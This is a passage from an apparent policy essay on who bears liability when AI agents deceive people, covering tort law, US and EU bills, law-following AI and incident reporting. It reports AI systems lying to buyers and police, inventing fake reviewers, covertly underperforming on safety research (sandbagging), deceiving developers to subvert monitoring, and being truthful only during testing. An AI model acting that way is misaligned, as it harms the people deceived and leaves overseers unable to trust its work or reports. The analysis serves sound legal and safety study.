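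Gabriel Weil thinks this remaining loss should fall on developers. In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, he argued that courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, which already carries strict liability. In a negligence trial, the court concentrates on particular precautions that the plaintiff can name. It seldom considers larger decisions, such as whether the developer should have done more research before releasing the system. Under strict liability, courts don't have to assess those decisions, because a developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to get them right.

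Suppose a developer's AI sales agents make false statements that cause an average of $3 million of harm a year. A monitoring system that costs $1 million a year would reduce that harm by $2.2 million, to $0.8 million, so a reasonable developer would install it. American courts often assess reasonable care this way, following Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in a case about a runaway barge.

| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without monitoring | Developer's yearly cost with monitoring | Who bears the remaining $0.8 million |
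|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | $1 million | Victims, who would in practice bear the full $3 million |
| Negligence | $2.2 million | $1 million | Victims |
| Strict liability | $3 million | $1.8 million | The developer |

The negligent developer pays $2.2 million rather than $3 million because the other $0.8 million of harm would have happened even with monitoring. Under either form of liability, the developer saves $1.2 million a year by installing the system. Strict liability therefore adds no incentive to take a well-known precaution, and only shifts the cost of the remaining $0.8 million of harm from the victims to the developer.

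Strict liability and negligence create different incentives to take further precautions. Suppose the developer's engineers think of a training method that costs $0.2 million a year and would reduce the remaining harm from $0.8 million to $0.5 million. A strictly liable developer adopts it, because it spends $0.2 million to save $0.3 million. Under negligence, the developer should also adopt it, but a victim can complain about its absence only if she knows the method exists. If the developer has kept the method secret, it can save $0.2 million by not using it. Neither rule would, or should, make the developer spend $0.4 million to prevent $0.3 million of harm.

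Strict liability also affects how many agents the developer sells. If the agents earn it $1.5 million a year before these costs, it makes $0.5 million under negligence and loses $0.3 million under strict liability. It would then have to raise its price, stop leasing to dealers who push their agents hard, or withdraw the product. That is the right result if the agents are worth only $1.5 million in total to everyone. But if many people benefit without paying, strict liability could force a product off the market even though it does more good than harm. In *Liability for AI Agents*, an economic analysis of tort law, Herbosch (2025) identifies benefits to outsiders as one of the few things that set AI apart from other products. He concludes that tort law needs targeted refinements for AI, not an overhaul.

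These calculations assume that victims discover they were deceived, but deception, unlike most harms, works by preventing discovery. In the example, monitoring saves the developer money only if more than about 45% of losses lead to payment. If 40% do, a strictly liable developer pays $1.2 million without monitoring and $1.32 million with it, so it saves money by letting the agents lie. Courts can correct for this by increasing damages. If 40% of losses are discovered, awarding two and a half times each loss restores the incentive to monitor. Weil makes a comparable argument about catastrophes. Because courts cannot collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or worse, he would let them award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become such disasters, even if nobody acted maliciously.

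Weil's main proposal does not fit the aunt's case very well. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the standard American summary of tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A sales agent that lies about mixers does not create that kind of risk. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders. For lost money, the better argument for strict liability is that the company profited from the risk and the victim had no say in it. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, similarly presents the rule as a way to shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

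### Bills and directives, and whether they cover lost money

Lawmakers have proposed several versions of liability without intent, which differ most in what they count as harm. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, and the aunt is a third party. Whether she would win depends on how the final bill defines harm. If it leaves the ordinary tort rules in place, a developer will argue that lost money alone does not count.

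Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products. This would avoid the problem in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, where the court held that product liability law did not cover the contents of a mushroom guide. The bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breach of an express warranty, and strictly liable for selling a system in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition.

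The bill defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that lying was never part of the design. Victims would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which matters when a lie goes undetected for a long time. The bill would also bar developers and operators from using their standard terms to waive rights or rule out a forum or procedure. This might help the 200,000 streaming customers who lost $12 each to bring a class action, although companies would argue that federal arbitration law still protects their clauses.

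Other details of the bill are less helpful to victims. A victim who alleges defective design generally has to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative, and the aunt would need an expensive expert to do that. The bill lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, so if the bakery is a company it may not be able to, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and medical-device litigation, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, where product liability has traditionally been strictest. Herbosch, by contrast, thinks there is a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

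European victims will soon have a stronger product liability law, but the aunt could not use it. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the directive makes it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. It expressly treats software as a product, requires no proof of fault, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. Its recitals state that pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. If a health chatbot lies about a medicine and a patient falls ill, the patient can recover lost wages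 because the loss follows from the illness, but someone who lost only money to a lie cannot recover it under the directive.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law that could have helped, the AI Liability Directive. It would have kept the requirement of fault, but it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. It covered any loss that national law compensates, so the aunt would have had a better chance in France, where the general rule on fault covers lost money, than in Germany, where the main negligence provision covers harm to interests such as health and property but not purely financial loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Without it, Europeans who lose only money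 must rely on contract, consumer law and their national rules on fault.

American states are considering their own versions. A New Jersey bill introduced in October 2026 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Under this bill, the aunt would have to show that writing to a dealer makes her a "user" of its chatbot and that losing money is an "injury". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, has published a model bill that would free victims from proving a defect only when the most advanced AI models cause catastrophic harm.

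| Law or proposal | Status | Who would pay, and when | Could the aunt recover her $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | The developer, even if careful | Depends on the definition of harm |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025, not law | The developer, for carelessness, a broken warranty or a defect | Yes, if she can prove one of these and that it caused her loss |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer, for a defect | No |
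| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Whoever was at fault, with easier proof | Would have depended on national law |
| New Jersey A5607 | In committee | The chatbot's provider, even if careful | Uncertain |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Model text | Developers of the most advanced models | No |

### Whether courts will do this on their own

Courts may not make these changes without a statute, though Treasury Secretary Bessent and others who prefer lawsuits to regulation might hope they will. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Plaintiffs would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there is no settled standard for reasonable AI safety practice. The Institute for Law & AI has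 also warned senators that courts may respond slowly because they can address only the facts of each case before them.

Calo is probably right about strict liability. Judges have rarely applied it to new activities, and an AI sales agent seems less dangerous than a store of dynamite. But he adds that negligence liability can still lead companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Courts can also make negligence easier to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from the event itself without examining the car's software. Similarly, if an agent tells a buyer that the machine passed inspection when the agent's own files show that it failed, a court could reasonably ask the dealer to explain.

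A legislature that wants strict liability for financial losses will still have to enact it. It could start by requiring operators to return what they gained. If the dealer has to take back the mixer and refund the price, it loses only a sale it should never have made, which is unlikely to deter honest dealers from using useful software. Compensating the aunt costs the dealer more, because it must pay for her loss as well as give up its own gain.

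### Insurance and defendants who cannot pay

Strict liability works best when companies can insure against it. A small dealer can more easily afford a premium of a few thousand dollars a year than a single $40,000 judgment. If insurers charge less to dealers who check their agents' messages, dealers also keep some incentive to be careful. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) advises underwriters to follow the new state proposals closely.

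Insurers have reason to be nervous about many businesses relying on the same AI agent. If 1,000 car dealers each employ a salesman, a few of the salesmen will be dishonest in any year and an insurer can predict roughly how many, but if the dealers all lease one AI agent, a bad update can make all of them liable in the same week. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries and damaged property anyway.

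Dropping the intent requirement makes insurance easier in one respect. Policies usually exclude fraud, and California law forbids insurers to cover a policyholder's wilful acts. A victim who proves that the dealer's manager meant to deceive her may therefore also release the insurer. A judgment based on negligence or strict liability does not release the insurer in this way.

Some developers will have neither insurance nor enough money to compensate victims. A start-up with $600,000 in assets can lose no more than that, whether its agent causes $600,000 of harm or $3 million, so liability gives it no financial reason to prevent the additional harm. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, as most American states do for drivers. The AI LEAD Act instead lets the victim collect from the operator if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The operator can then try to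 recover the money from the developer, though a claim against an insolvent company is seldom worth much. This gives operators a reason to ask who built their agent and whether that company could pay, but it would be hard on a small business that downloaded a free model from a developer abroad. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) would combine deterrence through liability with market incentives and quick relief for victims, a sensible approach where no defendant can pay.

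### Dividing the bill between developer and operator

An agent's behaviour depends on both the company that trained it and the business that deployed it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) finds few precedents for deciding which of them pays. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state bills would make developers and operators jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework.

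The AI LEAD Act puts most of the liability on developers. An operator is liable only if it substantially modifies the system, intentionally misuses it, or takes the place of a developer that cannot pay. If a solvent developer is in the case, the court must dismiss an operator that has not modified or misused the system in these ways. Lior also thinks that leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, because they can fix a fault for every customer at once. She would still hold operators partly responsible when their choices contribute to the harm.

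For lies that make money, the operator is a better first defendant than the developer. The dealer received the $40,000, and its name was on the message. The aunt knows where to find the dealer but may not know which company trained the agent. The dealer can then claim against the developer under their contract, and she need not take part in their dispute over training data.

This only works if the contract leaves the dealer something to claim. Software companies commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer has paid. If the dealer paid $6,000 for the agent last year, it would bear $34,000 of the aunt's loss under such a clause, even if the developer had ignored test results showing that the agent lied. The AI LEAD Act would prohibit developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in this way. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would void contracts that shift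 a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. It would let victims recover from any company in the chain, then divide the cost among the companies according to what each contributed.

Dividing liability by contribution gives more sensible results than dismissing the operator. Suppose the sales manager had told the agent to close the sale, whatever it takes. The AI LEAD Act would probably leave the developer to pay for the lie, because the agent was meant to close sales, and using a product as intended is neither modification nor misuse. A court that could weigh each side's contribution would charge part of the $40,000 to the dealer, whose manager gave the agent a reason to lie and kept the proceeds.

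## The case for duties on developers and operators before harm occurs

Some lawyers prefer duties that apply whether or not a victim appears, because many of the people affected by deception are poorly placed to sue. The aunt can argue about who owes her $40,000 because she knows that she lost it and why. Most of the 200,000 streaming customers do not know about their losses, and maintainers who trust other programmers a little less have no loss that a court would recognise. A food inspector can close a kitchen over a broken fridge without finding a sick customer or asking what the cook intended. A regulator could likewise penalise a dealer for using an untested AI sales agent, even if the agent had not yet lied to anyone.

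O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), give further reasons not to rely on lawsuits alone. Unlawful conduct by an agent can be hard to link to a particular loss and hard to detect, especially if the agent is good at deceiving people. Some defendants cannot pay, and government bodies are often immune from suit.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents themselves, without making them legal persons. Legal persons have both rights and duties, but the law can separate the two. Small children, for example, have many rights and few duties. An AI agent could have duties and no rights, which would make it what O'Keefe and colleagues call a "legal actor". They imagine a knife that could perceive an imminent murder and retract its own blade. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but it would be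 reasonable to require this one to retract. Ferguson's comparison of an AI agent to a hammer leaves out the agent's ability to check what it is about to do.

Software has no money to pay a fine, so people would have to make the duty effective. Developers would train agents to refuse unlawful acts, even those the operator ordered or would profit from. The law could then penalise anyone who developed, possessed, deployed or used an agent without this training. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that helps the user. The mixer agent behaved like one. A law-following version would still try to raise revenue, but would not unlawfully mislead buyers.

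Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each statute into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read a law and reason about it in ordinary language. Where the law is unclear, an agent might predict how a court would rule, as long as its prediction did not count on bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. AI companies have already taken steps in this direction. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's public guidelines for its models included a rule to comply with applicable laws.

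O'Keefe and colleagues accept that instructions and training do not guarantee obedience, so they would require some agents to pass a test of law-following before deployment. They are most confident about this for government AI agents, which could help officials abuse their power. For private companies, they worry that a licensing system could hold back innovation and personal freedom, and they suggest lighter duties, such as publishing which laws an agent is meant to follow and how reliably it does so. An agent that sells bakery equipment would probably face the lighter duties. Any pre-deployment test must also account for agents that tell the truth during testing because it helps them pass.

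O'Keefe and colleagues would support these duties with changes to private law. Courts could treat using a henchman as negligent in itself. They could also award damages for purely financial loss when an agent acted unlawfully, which would help the aunt. A buyer could cancel a contract such an agent had obtained. Law-following agents might also refuse to trade with agents that could not show they had passed the test, in which case the bakery's purchasing software would not have bought the mixer from the dealer's agent.

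### Lawful lies, and crimes that depend on a state of mind

An agent whose only constraint is the law can tell any lie the law permits, such as bluffing about its budget in a negotiation. It could also invent five reviewers for a piece of harmless free software, unless following the law includes keeping to a website's terms of service. O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle this, because they leave open which laws an agent must obey.

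O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as the main limit on agents because elected legislatures make the law, while a small group of company employees chooses an AI model's values. They cite Google's Gemini, whose attempts at diversity in 2024 led it to depict German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. This is a good reason for developers to be careful with contested values, but honesty is hardly contested. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves call it uncontroversial, and they do not claim that obeying the law is always enough. A developer could train a sales agent to be more honest than the law requires without offending many voters.

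Designing agents to follow the law does more to prevent lies that are unlawful but go unpunished. Hardly anyone sues over $12, but each false message to the streaming customers broke the law, so a law-following agent would have refused to send the first one.

Offences with a mental element are more difficult. If fraud requires dishonesty and software cannot be dishonest, an agent could lie without breaking the law on fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer an agent's state of mind from evidence, for instance by treating it as knowing whatever information it had in front of it. They also suggest giving agents a separate version of the offence. Their example is "deceptive business practice*", adapted from the American crime of deceptive business practices, which covers false written statements made to obtain property. An agent would commit this offence by making such a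 statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. The mixer agent would clearly qualify because it had the failed inspection report, whatever the manager knew.

The words "the same information" would excuse some agents. If the inspector had recorded a pass by mistake, the message to the bakery would still be false, but the agent would not have committed the offence. The test might also excuse the Anthropic model that published harmful code in a public library because it thought it was in a simulation. Training the model to obey the law would probably not have stopped it either, because it thought its target was not real, and no law forbids attacking a computer that does not exist.

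Pennsylvania's offence of giving the police invented information would be easy to redefine without intent. The model had no information about the killing and wrote that it did. Other offences depend almost entirely on intent. In spoofing, for example, only the plan to cancel the order separates the offence from normal trading. To define spoofing without intent, a legislature would have to rely on a pattern, such as the share of orders that a trading agent cancels within a second.

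### The EU's ban on deceptive techniques

The EU AI Act already bans some deceptive systems. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The system must lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. The ban covers both selling and using such a system, so it can reach both the developer and the operator.

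"Effect" is the most useful word in the article, because a regulator who had to prove an objective would face much the same problem as a fraud prosecutor. The word "purposefully" could bring that problem back, because it is unclear whether it describes only manipulative techniques or deceptive ones too. The Act's recitals say that the developer or operator need not have intended significant harm, and the European Commission accepted in its February 2025 guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The guidelines do not bind courts, but their reading suits autonomous deception well. A random error would still be hard to describe as a "technique", so the ban probably does not cover most hallucinations.

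Financial harm can count as significant, so the ban is broader in this respect than the revised Product Liability Directive. A $40,000 loss might close a small bakery but barely affect a chain. A $12 loss is not significant harm to any one customer, but the article also mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue that the customers' combined loss of $2.4 million is enough. The afternoon the software maintainer wasted on fake reviewers would not count as significant harm.

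Regulators may be reluctant to use the ban because it is so severe. If a useful sales agent misleads one customer in a hundred, an official may rather bring an ordinary consumer case than declare the whole system illegal. Victims can complain to the authorities, but the article does not give them a claim for damages.

### The duty to say that an AI is an AI

Article 50 applies even if no one is harmed and no one has a bad motive. Developers must design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. If Matt Robb had sold his keyboard in Paris, Meta would have had to build Muse so that the buyer knew he was writing to software. The duty protects only human beings, so it would not require notice to the bakery's AI purchasing agent.

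Disclosure rules out lies that depend on seeming human, such as Muse's "yep I'm here!" It would also have made it much harder for AISI's agent to pass off several invented programmers as real ones. The usual objection is that disclosure does not stop other lies. An agent can write "I am an AI assistant, and the mixer passed its inspection" and comply fully with Article 50, even if the mixer did not pass. California's bot law covers less than Article 50 because it requires an intent to mislead people about the bot's identity.

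Disclosure could weaken a victim's case. A dealer might argue that a buyer who knew she was talking to an AI should have checked what it told her. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google about its search summaries, but other courts may accept it. A legislature that requires disclosure should specify that disclosure is no defence to claims for false statements.

### Reporting models that deceive their developers

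California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protection.

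Reportable incidents include deception by the developer's own model. A California Assembly committee analysis quotes the clause, which applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", except during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a further condition, that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

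The condition about catastrophic risk excludes nearly all commercial deception. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition does cover unsupervised conduct by a model that would be theft by false pretences if a human did it, so California has already put something like O'Keefe and colleagues' asterisk into a statute. But at $40,000 per bakery, the mixer agent would have to cheat more than 25,000 bakeries in a single incident to exceed the $1 billion threshold.

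In November 2026, OpenAI found that one of its models had covertly done worse work on safety research. This case is closer to what the clause describes, because the model misled its own developer about safety work. But OpenAI would have to report the finding only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act has a comparable clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed also prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this prohibition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had praised the prohibition because it provided recourse against companies that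 failed to protect the public.

| Duty | Applies from | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a): no harmful deceptive techniques | February 2025 | Developers and operators | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1): disclosure that a system is AI | August 2026 | Developers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
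| California's SB 53: incident reports | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | $1 million per violation, for the largest developers |
| New York's RAISE Act: incident reports | January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### Incidents that nobody has noticed

SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the false Philadelphia tip, because nobody died and the model sent the false statement to the police, not to Anthropic. The October demand by the White House's Super Intelligence Force for incident reports goes much further, because it covers small incidents that the state laws do not. Stanciuc quotes its warning against "inadequate corrective action" as well as delay. However, a White House statement is not a statute, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring it. A statute would have to define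 an incident and specify when the time for reporting it starts.

The reporting deadlines in SB 53 and New York's law start only when a developer learns of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and, by its own account, another ten to tell the police. If SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic would have met its 15-day limit, but it would have missed New York's 72-hour limit by a week. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days in which nobody at the company knew about the tip.

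State officials also have trouble detecting violations. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* predicts that California will depend on whistleblowers to learn whether companies comply, and SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who work on the most serious risks. Whistleblowers can expose what a company knows and hides, but they cannot reveal an AI system's lie if no employee has seen it.

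Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a gentler approach. His Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system modelled on aviation's, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. Similar protection would make it less risky for AI companies to search their records for lies. The White House's threat to punish delay discourages a company that has not yet looked from doing so, because until it looks, it can truthfully say that it had nothing to report. A sensible law would combine leniency for prompt reports with a duty to keep records and search them. Victims should still be able to sue, since the law can spare a company a fine without denying them compensation.

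### Identifying agents and keeping records

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposes three principles for regulating agents: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will work for agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure. Kolt cites a 2024 paper on visibility by Alan Chan and colleagues, which discusses three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

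Monitoring and logs could have helped in the mixer case. Before the dealer's agent sent its message, a second program could have compared it with the inspection record and held it back for the manager. If the dealer had no such program, a log would at least show what the agent had sent and which records it had opened.

An identifier links an agent to its operator, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. If the five reviewers praising a new feature all had identifiers linked to one operator, the maintainer would know that they were not independent. But unless the platform checks everyone's identity, an agent can avoid using an identifier by opening ordinary accounts and pretending to be human, as AISI's agent did.

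### An agent that is loyal to its user

Warner's AI AGENT Act would require records and clear authority for agents that act for consumers on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

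The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), sets out duties like those of a fiduciary, a person such as a trustee who must put someone else's interests first. An agent may not benefit at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can see. The user can revoke the agent's authority at any time, and the agent cannot pass that authority to another agent without specific permission. Companies cannot use their terms of service to escape these duties.

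The FTC would treat a breach as a violation of one of its rules, so it could seek penalties for a first offence, which it generally cannot do under section 5 alone. Each affected user would count as a separate violation. If an assistant deceived 1,000 users, its provider could in theory face penalties of more than $50 million.

These duties suit cases where an agent deceives its own user. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that secretly sets up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that existing agency law does not clearly cover them. The draft's ban on self-dealing is clearly aimed at such arrangements, but it refers only to benefits for the agent and should also mention benefits for the company behind it.

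The draft protects outsiders much less than users. If Meta's Muse had been covered, Robb could have complained that sharing his address went against his reasonable expectations, but the draft includes no duty of honesty toward Usman, who made the wasted trip. A duty of loyalty to users may even encourage agents to lie to outsiders, because a false claim about a competing offer could get the user a better price. The draft does allow platforms to shut out agents that "repeatedly" facilitate fraudulent or malicious activity, but this does little for the first few victims. The dealer's agent would probably not be covered at all, since it wrote to the bakery directly.

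Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, objects that reliable records of what an agent did and why are not yet technically possible. This is a serious problem for recording an agent's reasons. But Warner's draft requires records of actions, and a company can record the messages an agent sends without understanding how the model works. A worse problem is that the draft lets users tell their agents to delete the records, so someone whose agent has just lied to a seller could erase the best evidence of the lie.

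Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also has no rule for who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Records may help a court establish what happened, but it would still need a rule from elsewhere to decide who pays.

### Compliance costs

Duties that apply before any harm also fall on companies that would never have caused any. SB 53 limits this burden by covering only models trained with enormous computing power, and most of its requirements apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency, to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. The AI AGENT Act is drafted less carefully, because it counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers. A hobbyist would have to register with the FTC before a home-built assistant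 could buy groceries through a platform's new interface for agents.

A basic duty need not take small operators much time. Suppose the dealer's agent sends 500 messages a week and an employee checks 25 of them at random against the company's records. At two minutes each, this takes 50 minutes. If one message in twelve contains a false claim, roughly the rate in the simulated vending businesses, the first week's check has an 89% chance of including at least one. If only one message in 500 is false, the chance is about 5% in the first week but 93% over a year. Sampling would quickly expose an agent that lies often, but one that rarely does could deceive many customers before anyone noticed.

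### Conflicts between state and federal law

Companies also complain about following different rules in each state. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws. *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* (2026), a draft federal bill from Senator Blackburn's office, includes in its full title the aim of "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

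A single federal reporting rule would be simpler than separate deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that SB 53 itself would be too weak as the national standard, and that federal agencies should be able to set minimum safety measures and update them. How much pre-emption would hurt victims depends on its scope. A federal law that replaced only the state reporting laws would not affect the bakery's claims, but one that also overrode state consumer protection and tort law could take away several of its best claims.

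### What software engineers can do better

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl argue that software engineering can deal with many of these problems better than rules designed for people. They use agency law to identify harms, then look for technical ways to prevent them. Much of their argument concerns APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. An API accepts only certain requests, so a pizza company can build one that rejects an agent's order for a thousand pizzas. The agent cannot persuade the API to make an exception, and the limit works without the threat of a penalty.

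Desai and Riedl also propose training AI agents in values, including the loyalty that agency law expects of human agents. According to The Regulatory Review, they want AI agents to explain their plans before acting so that users can catch mistakes early.

These methods work better against unwanted purchases than against lies. An email system will deliver either "the mixer passed" or "the mixer failed", because both are valid messages. A plan helps only if the agent describes it honestly and the user reads it. Training an agent to be loyal to its user would protect the dealer more than the bakery.

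Engineers can prevent some lies by having ordinary software, rather than the model, state certain facts. When a customer asks about an inspection, the dealer's software could copy the result directly from the database into the reply. The agent could still mislead the customer in the next sentence, but it could not change "failed" to "passed". This would be cheaper and more reliable than teaching the model the law of misrepresentation.

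A dealer that profits from its agent's false answers has little reason to pay for even a cheap safeguard, so a legal duty is still needed even when a technical fix exists. The law could require operators to ensure that their agents' statements about a product match the records those agents can open, and let engineers decide how. A regulator could then test the system by asking about a mixer whose records show that it failed, before a bakery buys it.

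## Proving what the AI system was aiming at and what its makers foresaw

A regulator can test the dealer's agent at any time, but the bakery's lawyers would have to explain a message it sent months earlier. Much of the disagreement about existing law depends on whether they can prove that the agent was trying to mislead the bakery and that somebody at the dealer or the developer foresaw lies like this. If they prove the agent's aim and the court treats that aim as the dealer's, the dealer can't defeat a deceit claim just by showing that no employee read the message. If they prove foresight, they may not need to prove the agent's aim, because negligence and recklessness depend on what the humans knew or should have known.

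### Inferring fault from a system's design

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose treating three features of an AI system as evidence of human fault. The goals it pursues are a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes is a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards show how much care its makers took. A plaintiff can demand records of all three, such as the reward function (the formula that scores a system's behaviour in training), logged risk warnings and the design of the safety filters. Mukherjee and Chang do not claim that AI systems have minds, and they do not want to make them legal persons. Gervais and Nay's five factors help a court decide whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional, while Mukherjee and Chang's three features are meant to show which human was at fault.

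Suppose the bakery's lawyers obtain the developer's training files and find that the agent scored points for every sale and lost none for false statements. Mukherjee and Chang would infer a specific intent from a goal that is itself unlawful, such as a reward for getting around copyright protection. They would read a broad goal that predictably leads to harm, such as "maximize user engagement at all costs", as suggesting recklessness or negligence. A reward for sales is a broad goal, so the files would not show that the developer intended the lie.

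The lawyers then find a log in which the agent's software gave the draft message a high risk score because it contradicted the inspection record. By this reasoning, the developer had constructive knowledge of the danger, which means the law treats it as knowing what it should have known. The message still went out because nobody had made the software hold back high-scoring messages. Doing so would have cost very little compared with a $40,000 loss, so the omission was probably negligent under Learned Hand's test.

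Mukherjee and Chang also draw a diagram of everyone who influenced the outcome and give each link a weight. They apply this to the US government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords and allegedly relied on competitors' confidential data. They give the link between RealPage and its software a heavy weight because the software was allegedly meant to replace competition with coordination. In the mixer case, the developer's link would be the heaviest if training had produced the lie. The dealer's link would be heavier if the manager had seen the risk scores and ignored them.

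This is a sensible way to organise a negligence case, but it helps less with a claim that requires intent or knowledge. Constructive knowledge is not scienter, so the risk log alone would not prove deceit unless somebody had read it. The reward function shows what the developer encouraged, which may differ from what the agent was pursuing when it wrote a particular message. For example, an agent trained to make sales could still write "passed" out of habit rather than to make a sale.

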